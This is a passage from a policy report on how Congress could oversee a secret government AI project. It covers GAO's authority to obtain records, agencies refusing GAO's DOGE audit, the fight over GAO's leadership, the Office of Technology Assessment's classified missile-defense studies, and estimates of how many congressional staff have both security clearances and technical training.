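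The act probably improves GAO's chances, but it doesn't guarantee that a judge would hear the case. Congress can authorize a lawsuit, but the Constitution still requires the plaintiff to show an injury. A judge could conclude that the new authorization is as general as the 1980 one and that Congress's injury is still too vague.

GAO would have its best chance in court if a committee had subpoenaed the same records or voted to support the suit, because the injury would be easier to show. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a House committee had standing to enforce its subpoena to Don McGahn, a former White House counsel. The 2017 act did not change the exceptions for intelligence records.

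### Pressure outside the courts

GAO's easiest response to a refusal is to report it publicly, naming the agency, what it withheld and which questions GAO could not answer as a result. Congress and reporters can follow up on those details, but this approach depends on the agency being embarrassed.

GAO can also ask a committee to subpoena the records. A committee has stronger constitutional standing than GAO, and it can summon the officials to explain their refusal in public. If they still withhold the records, the House or Senate can hold them in contempt and refer them for prosecution. However, the Justice Department has long declined to prosecute officials who withhold records on the president's instructions.

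Congress can put more pressure on an agency by holding back money. In the defense policy act for fiscal 2026, it withheld a quarter of the travel funds of the defense secretary's office until the Pentagon provided unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. Such a law needs the president's signature or a veto override, but a president may not want to reject a whole defense bill over one office's travel.

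These methods would be harder to use for a secret AI project. If the project's existence were classified, GAO could report the refusal only to members and aides with the right access. A committee could still withhold money through a classified part of a spending bill, but most of the members voting on it might not know why.

### The DOGE refusals

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025 to cut spending and modernize federal software. Agencies set up their own DOGE teams. Under the order, agency heads had to give DOGE's central staff full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems. Members of Congress worried that this access could expose sensitive data or let someone alter it.

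The senior Democrats on several committees and five other Democratic lawmakers asked GAO to investigate. For *DOGE* (2026), GAO reviewed six agencies from March 2025 to September 2026 to find out which systems DOGE teams could use and whether the agencies had made sure the teams followed security rules.

| Agency | Which systems could the team use? | Did the team follow security rules? |
|---|---|---|
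| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Partial answer | Records of a privacy briefing for six members and security training for four |
| Department of Education | Partial answer | Signed rules of behavior from five of six members |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial answer | Background check under way for one member; a 2017 check for another, with no confirmation of the result |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial answer | No answer |
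| Small Business Administration | No answer | No answer |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | No answer | No answer |

The four agencies that gave partial answers reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, which handled contracts, grants, personnel and finances. GAO could not tell whether team members could read personal information in those systems or change the data.

*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agencies gave several reasons for withholding information. NOAA's general counsel did not think GAO had the authority to audit an agency for a committee's senior minority member. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate.

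NOAA's argument had a little merit, because section 717 does not mention minority members. It lets either chamber, a committee with jurisdiction, or the Comptroller General start an evaluation of a program. But because the Comptroller General can do so without any request, it should make little legal difference that the idea came from a minority member.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau complained of an "undue burden" and told GAO that its requests showed "a fundamental lack of understanding of federal executive personnel management." The bureau, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO replied that it had routinely obtained the same kind of information for other cybersecurity audits and kept it confidential. GAO has the better argument here too, because section 716 has no general exception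 for records involved in a lawsuit.

Two earlier reviews show what GAO could find when it had better access. In April 2026, GAO reported that a DOGE team had received broad access to three Treasury payment systems, that the Treasury had not fully applied its security controls, and that one team member had failed to secure information properly. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff had used the personnel systems they asked for. GAO may therefore be able to clear an agency that cooperates, but it could neither clear nor fault the six agencies on the main questions.

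GAO had met similar refusals when it reviewed DOGE's staffing. It could not verify whether all DOGE employees had completed the steps meant to prevent conflicts of interest, according to *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* (Newhouse, 2026).

GAO's legal position is strongest in cases like these. The systems were largely unclassified, so the agencies could not rely on either the exception for foreign intelligence records or the Justice Department's 1988 opinion. Yet after 18 months GAO still could not answer its main questions. An agency running a secret AI project could make much stronger legal arguments, and far fewer people would know that it had refused.

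The refusals would make a fairly good test of the 2017 act, but one weakness, as in the Cheney case, is that the request came from members of the minority party. That could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and can issue subpoenas through the committees.

### The case against GAO

The White House budget office has long argued that GAO, as part of the legislative branch, has no authority over the executive branch. This argument has some basis in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). The Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General could not order spending cuts, because Congress can remove the Comptroller General and so may not give that official the job of carrying out the law. But GAO is not carrying out the law when it collects information for Congress. The argument is stronger against GAO's lawsuits, since suing to enforce the law is usually the executive branch's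 job.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, also accuses GAO of bias. He wrote that it "has become hyper partisan" and that its legal findings depend on whether Democrats hold the White House (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). GAO has repeatedly found that the Trump administration illegally withheld money Congress had approved, including $810 million in September 2026. But in 2014 it also found that the Obama administration had broken budget law by transferring five Guantánamo detainees without giving Congress the required notice.

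Other critics want GAO to find more savings. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* (2026) notes that GAO's latest estimate of its benefits was $68 for every dollar of its budget, well below its ten-year average of $116. The foundation also called GAO's response to some instructions from Congress "halfhearted." When Congress asked how much GAO's open recommendations could save, GAO used a computer simulation to estimate a range of $106 billion to $208 billion, but did not provide a detailed list of the recommendations behind it. GAO was also about two years late in starting a pilot project to set deadlines for new recommendations.

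These complaints seem fair, and when GAO is slow to finish work for Congress, it has a harder time asking Congress for help against an agency. But savings are a poor measure of GAO's work on secret programs, because an audit that found a dangerous flaw in how a project tested its AI model might save no money.

### Who will decide whether to sue?

The power to demand records and sue belongs to the Comptroller General. Orice Williams Brown, as acting head, legally has the same powers and will stay until the Senate confirms a successor. An acting head could still be more cautious about starting a long lawsuit that a successor might have to finish or drop.

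GAO has been cautious with its separate power to sue over withheld money. Rosenberg reported that a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested only GAO may be able to bring such cases, and that lawmakers from both parties had urged it to sue. By mid-November 2026, GAO had not sued the Trump administration.

Eric Ueland, President Trump's nominee to replace Brown, works for Vought as the budget office's deputy director for management. If the Senate confirms him, he could hold the post until 2041. He would decide whether to sue agencies he recently helped manage, and Vought could block some of those suits by issuing a certificate. Ueland told senators, "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026).

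The commission of congressional leaders that is supposed to recommend candidates to lead GAO did not meet this time. Republican aides asked some Democratic offices for names on a Wednesday afternoon and wanted them by eight the next morning, according to *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee handling the nomination, replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that the two parties had simply sent separate lists the last time.

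Paul was right that there were separate lists in 2010, but the commission had interviewed about 20 candidates first. The parties also disagreed in the 1990s, and President Clinton chose Walker, who was on both parties' lists and Clinton's own.

The committee approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December 2026, with every Democrat opposed. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, objected to the abandonment of the selection process and kept Ueland out of the group of nominees that the Senate plans to confirm together. According to Anderson (2026), in *GAO Watchdog*, the nomination was still pending as of 5 December, but Senate leaders would have to find time for a separate vote. Another Republican critic, Senator John Curtis, had accepted Ueland's assurances of independence. If this Congress ends without a vote, the nomination lapses. Trump could submit it again, but the Senate's Democratic leader,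 Chuck Schumer, has promised a bipartisan selection, according to Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*.

### The budget fight

The House has also tried to shrink GAO. At an April 2025 hearing, printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), GAO asked for nearly $934 million. Gene Dodaro, then its head, said that even a flat budget would leave it with about 126 fewer people by the end of that fiscal year. House appropriators proposed about $415 million, roughly half of what GAO then had. Congress eventually kept GAO's funding flat.

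The House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would cut GAO's budget by a quarter and stop the Comptroller General from suing over withheld money unless Congress specifically authorized it, as Heller reported. The Senate draft has no such ban. The House ban would not apply to suits over records, but a smaller GAO would have fewer lawyers and auditors to spend months pursuing a refusal. Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and Congress may extend it and leave GAO's budget to the new Democratic majorities.

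## What did Congress lose with the Office of Technology Assessment?

GAO's auditors may get access to a secret program and still be unable to judge its technology. Congress once had a separate agency for judging technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. In the 1980s some of OTA's staff held high clearances and studied President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles.

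### How OTA worked

Congress wanted its own experts because many of the government's scientific advisers answered to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a program. Congress would have the same problem with a secret AI project if the only experts with clearance worked for the project.

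A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, controlled OTA. The chair alternated between the two chambers. A director with a six-year term ran the office and sat on the board without a vote. In 1984 OTA had about 145 permanent staff, around 100 of them scientists, engineers, physicians and lawyers, and its budget for the next fiscal year was $15.55 million. These details come from *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical review for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group.

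A full assessment usually began with a committee's request, which the board had to approve. A small team then did the work with help from contractors and an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people. As many as 100 outsiders might comment on the draft. The director and the board both had to approve the final report. An assessment took one to two years and cost about $500,000 on average.

The Office of Technology Assessment relied heavily on people from outside the government. More than 1,500 of them contributed to its work in a single year, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1986). Over its lifetime it produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other publications, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die*.

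In its assessments, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave Congress several options instead of a recommendation. For example, *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985) compared seven approaches, from a ban on all weapons in space to a race to build them. Offering options probably made it easier for OTA's board, which was split evenly between the parties, to approve reports on subjects that divided them.

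### Ashton Carter's paper

In March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." This led to a research program called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed "Star Wars." OTA expected questions from Congress, so it hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who became secretary of defense three decades later.

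According to Warner, Carter and Peter Sharfman, who ran OTA's program on international security, held a form of Q clearance that let them attend briefings on the designs of particular nuclear weapons. Only a handful of committee staff had clearances that high. In October 1983 Carter spent three days at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, where scientists briefed him on Excalibur, a proposed X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion.

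*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter 1984) examined lasers and other weapons meant to destroy missiles in the first minutes of flight, while their engines were still burning. The American MX missile's engines burned for about three minutes, until it reached an altitude of 200 kilometers. Pentagon studies had found that a missile of about the same size, with a 25 percent smaller payload, could finish burning in under a minute, at 80 to 90 kilometers. Some beam weapons cannot reach that far down into the atmosphere, so the Soviets could make missile defense much harder by building faster-burning missiles.

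Carter wrote that he had full access to classified information but didn't need it to give readers an adequate picture. The physics was well known, and the weapons were still such vague ideas that secret details made little difference. John Gibbons, OTA's director, read long passages of the paper to a Senate committee on 25 April 1984. He appeared to agree that the prospect of a successful defense was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation."

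### Did the paper reveal secrets?

According to Warner, Sharfman gave OTA's draft to an official in the Army's missile defense office in March 1984 and asked whether it was accurate and whether it contained anything sensitive. On 10 April the official warned that some of the material was sensitive and fell under the Energy Department and the Pentagon's SDI office. Sharfman and Carter did not ask the SDI office to clear the paper, and apparently never consulted the Energy Department. A senator released the paper two weeks after the warning.

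OTA's board did not approve the paper either. Full assessments needed the board's approval, but this was a "background paper" and cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend without approval.

A Livermore scientist wrote to Senator Ted Stevens, a member of OTA's board, that the paper revealed unpublished ideas "in several instances." Senator James McClure asked the FBI to investigate, but the FBI replied that it needed a request from the board or from one of the executive agencies involved. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to ask because it would have had to publicly identify the sensitive passages and admit that its own security procedures had been poorly coordinated. Senator Orrin Hatch took the matter to the Senate Ethics Committee.

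OTA was careless, because it had a specific warning and two other offices it could ask. The evidence that it revealed secrets is weaker. Warner, who thought the paper had compromised national security, doesn't identify any secret in it or make clear whether Carter changed the draft after the warning. The Pentagon's silence doesn't settle the question, because pointing to a secret passage would have confirmed the secret.

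The Pentagon also objected to the paper's conclusions and asked Gibbons in June to withdraw it because of "numerous errors." Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside experts, who advised him to keep it. They included William Perry, a former senior Pentagon official, and the physicist Charles Townes, who had publicly opposed SDI. Warner considered all three unsympathetic to missile defense, so their support was not the best test of the paper's accuracy.

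The dispute led OTA and the Pentagon to start drafting a standard security review for every OTA publication that used sensitive Pentagon material.

### What the CIA showed OTA

Meanwhile, OTA had begun a full assessment of missile defense for the House Armed Services and Senate Foreign Relations committees. The CIA's *Request from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* (1984), a declassified file, records what OTA's staff asked to see. In August 1984 three people working on the study already had access to compartmented intelligence (SCI). One had it through the government's arms control agency, which had lent him to OTA. Two more analysts were waiting for approval.

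CIA analysts briefed OTA for two hours in August and again in September. The second briefing, at the Top Secret codeword level, covered Soviet missile defenses and directed-energy research. The CIA also explained what it did not know about Soviet progress toward a laser weapon in space. But it held back three reports until it had approved OTA's storage for secret papers.

In November OTA asked for another briefing and six CIA publications, including two National Intelligence Estimates. One CIA official worried about the sensitivity of the material, and another wanted to consult the National Security Council before dealing further with OTA on the subject. According to a CIA memo, the agency's dealings with OTA, like those with GAO, were "not based on fixed guidelines." The file does not show whether OTA got the publications.

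OTA was asking about Soviet weapons, and the CIA often helped GAO with questions about foreign threats too. So the briefings are weak evidence that the CIA would have let OTA assess one of the CIA's own projects.

The CIA could also be strict about what OTA published. OTA analyst Michael Callaham asked the agency to check two paragraphs on satellites that quoted only public sources. According to the CIA's *Letter to Michael B. Callaham (Sanitized)* (1984), the agency wanted one sentence classified as Secret. The sentence apparently quoted a 1979 magazine article in which Congressman Les Aspin wrote that satellite cameras could in theory photograph an object one foot across. Aspin's figure was already public, but the CIA may have worried that a government report would seem to confirm it.

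### The 1985 report

The office's full assessment, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), had a 21-member advisory panel that included Carter, former defense secretary Robert McNamara, and managers from companies that built missiles. Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had signed a letter attacking Carter's paper, also took part. Warner complained that opponents of SDI outnumbered sympathizers by about four to one.

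OTA was more cautious than Carter had been. It concluded that the United States could already build a defense that would make a Soviet attack on hardened targets, such as missile silos, much more expensive. But it also concluded that no defense could ensure the survival of nearly everyone in the country if the Soviets were determined to keep their ability to destroy cities. OTA found it impossible to say how well an affordable system would work. It set out several possible research programs, from SDI itself to a slower effort with no plan to deploy anything.

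Secrecy limited the report in two ways. OTA could not discuss in detail how each side might respond to the other's countermeasures, because many of the ideas were classified. The executive branch had also refused to give Congress a study it had done on how missile defense would affect future strategy.

Representative Morris Udall, the board's vice chairman, wrote in OTA's annual report that both sides of the debate had used OTA's work on missile defense and anti-satellite weapons extensively. Udall had an interest in praising OTA, but use by both sides is some evidence against the charge of bias.

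### The 1988 report

Congress then passed a law requiring a second study, with a classified report and a public version, on whether SDI was feasible, whether the system could survive an attack, and whether anyone could write the software. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) is the public version. The panel again included both critics and people from the weapons laboratories and defense companies, and SDI's chief scientist attended as an observer.

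The missile defense software would have to track thousands of objects and assign weapons to them within minutes. OTA noted that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after years of use and repair. A missile defense could not improve that way, because its first real use would probably be its only one. OTA concluded that the system had a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure, which it defined as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance.

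SDI officials replied that they could test the software adequately and that the military had deployed other systems, such as the Navy's Aegis ship defense, without testing them completely. OTA had considered Aegis and thought it too different from a full missile defense to serve as a model. The United States never built the SDI system, so nobody could check OTA's prediction.

OTA also doubted that the satellites would survive. Soviet nuclear weapons launched from the ground could seriously weaken the first version of the defense, and attacks during deployment might prevent the United States from finishing the system. SDI officials thought they could protect the satellites, but OTA found that they and their contractors had done "no serious study" of what would happen if both countries had similar weapons in space. Auditors could have confirmed that the study was missing, but recognizing that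 the program needed one took technical and strategic knowledge.

OTA gave Congress the classified version at the end of August 1987. OTA and the Pentagon did not agree on a public version until the following spring, and OTA published it in May 1988. OTA complained that the bureaucracy moved "very slowly" or not at all. The SDI office, whose program OTA was criticizing, helped end the deadlock.

Even then, the Pentagon would not agree to release the last three chapters, on countermeasures and the system's survival. OTA printed their tables of contents and kept their main conclusions in the summary, but the public could not read the analysis behind them. The Pentagon could reasonably have feared that a list of the system's weaknesses would help the Soviets, even if each weakness was already known. OTA argued that the chapters were too general to help an adversary and that withholding them "stifles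 rational public debate." This account of the dispute is OTA's, but Congress had specifically asked for a public version of a study on whether the system could survive.

### Why Congress closed it

In 1995, after Republicans won control of both chambers, Congress eliminated OTA's funding as part of a wider effort to shrink the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics thought OTA's reports were slow, expensive and sometimes biased, and that only a narrow group in Congress used them. Their central argument was that OTA duplicated others' work, and that GAO, the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies or universities could take over.

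OTA was too slow when a committee needed advice within weeks, so the complaint about speed was fair in those cases. But Congress was debating SDI for years, so a report that took two years was still useful. The security review accounted for about seven months of the wait for the public version of the 1988 report. OTA could also work faster. Carter's paper appeared 13 months after Reagan's speech, but OTA had skipped the board's approval and a proper security review.

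The argument that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere was weak for secret programs. The Pentagon had set up expert panels on missile defense, but they worked for the administration that was promoting it. University scientists without access to classified information could criticize the Strategic Defense Initiative only from public information. GAO had that access but did not yet have a staff of scientists comparable to OTA's.

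Stevens warned in March 1984 that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking on such partisan subjects. But Congress did not close OTA until 11 years later, and Stevens praised its work when he became chairman of its board. The Congressional Research Service does not list leaks among the main complaints about OTA.

### What replaced it

Congress began asking GAO to do technology assessments in 2002. GAO produced 16 through 2019, about as many as OTA had completed in a typical year. In January 2019, with encouragement from Congress, GAO created its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA). The team started with 49 analysts and planned to grow to 140, close to OTA's permanent staff in 1984. GAO's total staff is now shrinking, which makes that growth harder.

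Congress also asked whether it needed a new agency. In *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019), the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises the government, identified six kinds of help Congress needs, from answers within hours to full technology assessments. None of the six is specific to secret programs. The academy found some gaps. For example, people it interviewed wanted a "standing roster of experts," according to the American Institute of Physics.

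The academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a small office under a congressional science adviser. It did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress had already spent years building up GAO's work in this area. It also recommended that Congress hire more scientific staff of its own, since expert advice is of little use to people who lack the time or training to understand it.

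STAA has some advantages over OTA. GAO offers "just-in-time" technical help as well as long assessments, which addresses part of the complaint about speed. STAA can also use GAO's legal right to agency records. Its analysts could work with auditors who already know how to get into special access programs, and GAO has a set procedure for disputing a refusal by the Pentagon.

But STAA also inherits GAO's disputes with the executive branch. In 1984, CIA officials treated OTA as an occasional "customer" for information about the Soviet Union, while they had long regarded GAO as an auditor to keep out. An agency might be more willing to explain an AI model to technical advisers than to people who also examine its spending. The advisers would still need test results and access to the model, which are much harder to get than a briefing.

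STAA also has less independence within Congress than OTA, which had its own director, budget and board. STAA's head works for the Comptroller General. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress* supported a bill, which failed, to give STAA its own legal powers and budget line. The foundation preferred building on STAA to starting again because STAA already had funding. Building on STAA makes sense for public work on technology, but for secret programs it would leave both of Congress's main sources of outside scrutiny under the Comptroller General, whom the president nominates.

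### Attempts to bring OTA back

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final spending law included no money for it. The $6 million was less than 40 percent of OTA's 1985 budget, even before adjusting for inflation.

In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a congressional commission, returned to the idea of a science adviser. Its draft *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create an office to direct questions to GAO, the Congressional Research Service and others, and to do extra research when none of them could answer. The commission was still looking for members of Congress to sponsor the draft.

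A bill with sponsors, H.R. 10946, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, followed on 29 October. It has the support of four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026) quotes lead sponsor Mark Takano's argument that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future."

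*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes a bill that would replace OTA with a Congressional Office of Technology that answers questions within two weeks. The office would also report on important trends in technology and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service. The bill specifies no funding, and earlier versions failed to advance. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

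Two weeks may be enough to explain how companies test AI models, but not to examine a model that an agency keeps secret. Will's description of the bill mentions neither clearances nor classified work. The office might hire scientists and engineers for up to a year while they are on leave from universities, companies or research groups, and some could spend much of that time waiting for a clearance. It could save time by borrowing people who already have clearances, as OTA did in 1984, but many of them would come from the executive branch.

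## How many people working for Congress have both clearance and technical skill?

Unless Congress creates a new technology office, it has to rely on the people it already employs. Probably between 25 and 135 of them have both technical training and a TS/SCI clearance, which is needed for the most closely held intelligence. This is a rough estimate because Congress doesn't publish how many of its staff hold such clearances or what those people studied.

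### Who needs a clearance

Members of Congress do not need clearances, because their office entitles them to see classified information, according to POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*. House members, unlike senators, must swear an oath not to disclose it. Staff generally do need a clearance, as the Congressional Research Service explained in May 2026.

Each House member may have two cleared aides in their personal office. These aides can get Top Secret clearances but not access to compartmented intelligence (SCI). The ban also applies to aides who split their time between a member and a committee, because they count as the member's aides. It even covers aides who already have SCI access through military reserve duty, according to *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026) from the American Governance Institute, which campaigns for a stronger Congress.

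Senators may also have two cleared aides, and a third if they sit on certain national security committees. They can add a cleared system administrator and one cleared fellow or employee on loan from the executive branch. Party leaders can waive these limits.

For decades, a job in a senator's own office did not qualify anyone for SCI either. POGO's *Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* (2020) says that Senator Chris Murphy proposed an amendment in 2019 to let each senator on a committee that oversees sensitive programs have one aide with TS/SCI clearance, but he withdrew it. The Hill's *Senators’ personal office staffers to get top security clearance* (2021) reported that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced in November 2021 that every senator could choose one personal office aide to apply for TS/SCI, in addition to the existing allowance. The Congressional Research Service's account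 omits the 2021 change because it relies on a Senate manual from 2020.

As of May 2026, the House had not followed the Senate in allowing personal offices a staffer with TS/SCI clearance. Members of the House intelligence committee had asked for aides with that clearance but did not get them, according to First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021).

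Committee staff can get clearances more easily. In both chambers, the committee's chair decides which jobs need a clearance, and the people in those jobs can get SCI access. On the Senate intelligence committee, each member also picks one cleared staff member. On House committees, the chair and the senior minority member generally control hiring and firing, so other members depend on experts who work for those two.

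Getting a clearance can take a year or more, and House and Senate staff cannot get interim ones. The House Sergeant at Arms has reported on how long staff wait, but marked the report as controlled information, which limits its public release.

### A briefing without an adviser

When a US strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani on 3 January 2020, only 37 of the 100 senators had an aide with clearance for sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The others could ask a committee's staff for help, but they could not discuss compartmented intelligence about the strike with anyone on their own staff. Some senators wanted to be able to bring an aide to classified briefings on events like this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*.

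House members are still in this position. Suppose officials tell a representative that a secret AI model refused 99 percent of requests to help with a cyberattack. An engineer would ask how hard the testers had tried to get around the refusals, and whether someone could remove them by retraining the model, but the representative may not think to. If the briefing is compartmented, the representative cannot discuss it afterward with an aide in the office who has a computer science degree. The aide could use public research to suggest questions beforehand, but could not help judge the answers.

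The chair of the House intelligence committee decides, in consultation with the senior minority member, whether representatives who aren't on the committee may attend its closed briefings or see its classified papers. The committee can offer them a summary instead. It also sets rules on whether they may take notes or bring cleared staff, and it can limit their access at the executive branch's request.

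### Counting the people with clearances

The public figures come from different years, and some count all of a committee's staff. The committee figures are from the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* and Petersen's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (2023), which took them from telephone directories. Petersen warned that directories can miss people or list some who have left. The GAO figure comes from a letter GAO sent to the Senate, cited in FAS's *GAO and Intel* (2008).

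| Group | Number | Year | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Senate staff | 284 | 2019 | People with TS/SCI |
| All House staff | No public figure | | |
| Senate intelligence committee | 42 | 2022 | All staff |
| House intelligence committee | 35 | 2023 | All staff |
| Senate Armed Services Committee | 52 | 2022 | All staff |
| House Armed Services Committee | 56 | 2023 | All staff |
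| GAO | 73 | 2008 | People with SCI access |
| Congressional Research Service | No public figure | | |
| Congressional Budget Office | No public figure | | |

Another 353 Senate staff had Secret or Top Secret clearances in 2019. In 2008, 1,000 of GAO's 3,153 employees had Top Secret clearances, and only about one in 14 of those 1,000 could see compartmented intelligence.

In 1978, 431 people across Congress and its support agencies had compartmented clearances. The intelligence agencies then pressed Congress to cut the number. POGO argued in its 2018 testimony, *Need for Expanded Clearances for Congressional Staffers*, that the House had become less capable of overseeing intelligence. That may be true, but we can't confirm it by comparing clearance counts, because the 1978 total does not separate out the House and nobody has published a recent House count.

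McClanahan told a House subcommittee in 2022 that GAO had more employees with TS/SCI clearance than the two intelligence committees had staff combined. He repeated the claim in his 2024 testimony, but gave no figure either time. The 2022 directories list 42 staff for the Senate committee and 32 for the House committee, 74 in total. GAO's last public count was 73, so the claim would be true if GAO had added at least two people by 2022. It probably had, because it has audited the intelligence agencies more often since the DNI's 2011 directive. The claim is therefore likely true, but nobody outside GAO can confirm it without a newer count.

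The comparison also doesn't show how much intelligence work each group does. Intelligence committee staff oversee intelligence full time, while a GAO auditor may need SCI only for an occasional weapons review. In 2008 David Walker, then Comptroller General, told senators that he thought GAO had enough cleared analysts to do more intelligence work, depending on how many requests it received. Those analysts would have had to be taken off other audits (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Government-Wide Intelligence Community Management Reforms*, 2008).

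At the same hearing, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists said Congress had about 50 intelligence staff to oversee about $50 billion in secret spending, or about $1 billion each.

### How many have technical training?

Job titles give little indication of who has both clearance and technical skill. The House Armed Services Committee's *Committee Resolution No. 4* lists the committee's 52 staff members for the Congress that began in January 2025. Seven are subcommittee staff directors and 25 are "professional staff members," a title that could belong to an aerospace engineer or a former campaign aide.

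GAO does not publish how many of the scientists on its technology team, STAA, have TS/SCI clearances. In 2008, about 2.3 percent of GAO's employees had SCI access. At that rate, a team of 140, the size STAA planned to reach, would include about three people with SCI access. The real number could easily be higher, since some of STAA's subjects are military.

An estimate for all of Congress has to start with the number of people who have TS/SCI:

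- **Senate:** 284 to 384. The higher figure assumes that every senator has used the 2021 change to add someone new.
- **House:** 100 to 250, a guess based on the size of the committees that handle secrets.
- **GAO:** 70 to 200, starting from the 2008 count and allowing for growth.
- **Congressional Research Service and Congressional Budget Office:** 10 to 50 together, which is little more than a guess.

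That makes roughly 450 to 900 people. If between 5 and 15 percent of them have a degree or several years' work in science, engineering or computing, Congress has about 25 to 135 people with both the clearance and the technical background. The percentages are assumptions, so the true number could fall outside this range. A survey of cleared staff would give the actual number, and Congress could publish the totals without naming anyone.

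Only some of these people could help examine a frontier AI project. A physicist who follows satellites may know little about testing language models. Congress probably has no more than a dozen cleared people who have trained or tested large models, and it may have none.

Many people with both a clearance and technical skill got them by working for the agencies that Congress oversees. Walker complained at the 2008 hearing that key staff often moved back and forth between the intelligence agencies and the intelligence committees. He wanted more work for GAO, so he had a reason to stress this. People who have worked inside an agency know where to look for problems, but they may also hope to work there again.

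### How Congress has borrowed experts

The Senate Intelligence Committee once had a Technical Advisory Group, a panel of cleared experts from outside Congress. A committee report from about 2001 lists four of the group's studies: "Rebuilding the NSA," on intercepted communications; "Bringing Technology in from the Cold," on human spies; one on satellite imagery; and one on using sensors to identify things such as missiles by their physical traces. An earlier committee report also has a section on the group's work, so the group did more than a single emergency project.

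These studies dealt with how the agencies collected intelligence, which the CIA generally refused to discuss with GAO. The group therefore gave Congress technical advice on subjects its auditors could not examine. Working for a committee the agencies already accepted probably helped the experts. It is less clear how much the agencies changed as a result. Part-time advisers could review a program and recommend changes, but they would have had trouble following it from month to month.

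The House Appropriations Committee uses investigators. Its draft bill for fiscal 2027 would give it $31.3 million for salaries and expenses, including "studies and examinations of executive agencies" (House Appropriations Committee, 2026). The committee could hire temporary staff and reimburse agencies for services, which would let it bring in a specialist who already has a clearance instead of waiting a year for someone to be cleared. The $31.3 million covers the whole committee, so it can't be used to estimate how much investigating the committee does.

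These investigators have long dealt with the CIA, which by 1977 had written guidelines for giving them information. An agency also has good reason to answer the committee that decides its budget. But a specialist on loan from one agency may hesitate to embarrass another, and is unlikely to be the best judge of a project run by their own employer.

Fellowships bring in people with newer skills. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. These fellowships have given many offices a scientist or engineer they could not otherwise have hired, but mostly for unclassified work. A fellow from a university or an AI company usually arrives without a clearance, and a one-year fellowship could end before the clearance is granted. In the House, a fellow in a member's own office could not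 get SCI access at all.

Fellows from the executive branch can start sooner, because a senator may take one who already has a clearance. A mathematician on loan from the NSA could be very useful to a senator, but would normally return to the NSA afterward. The House Armed Services Committee also lets each of its members name a personal aide and an alternate to see its classified information. Both may be fellows, and both must have Top Secret clearances and a need to know.

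### The case against more clearances

Opponents worry most about leaks. In 2021 the Pentagon stopped requiring members of Congress and the staff of the defense and intelligence committees to fill out a screening questionnaire before getting access to its special access programs. A Pentagon official told The Washington Times (2021) that the change could be "devastating" to the protection of those programs.

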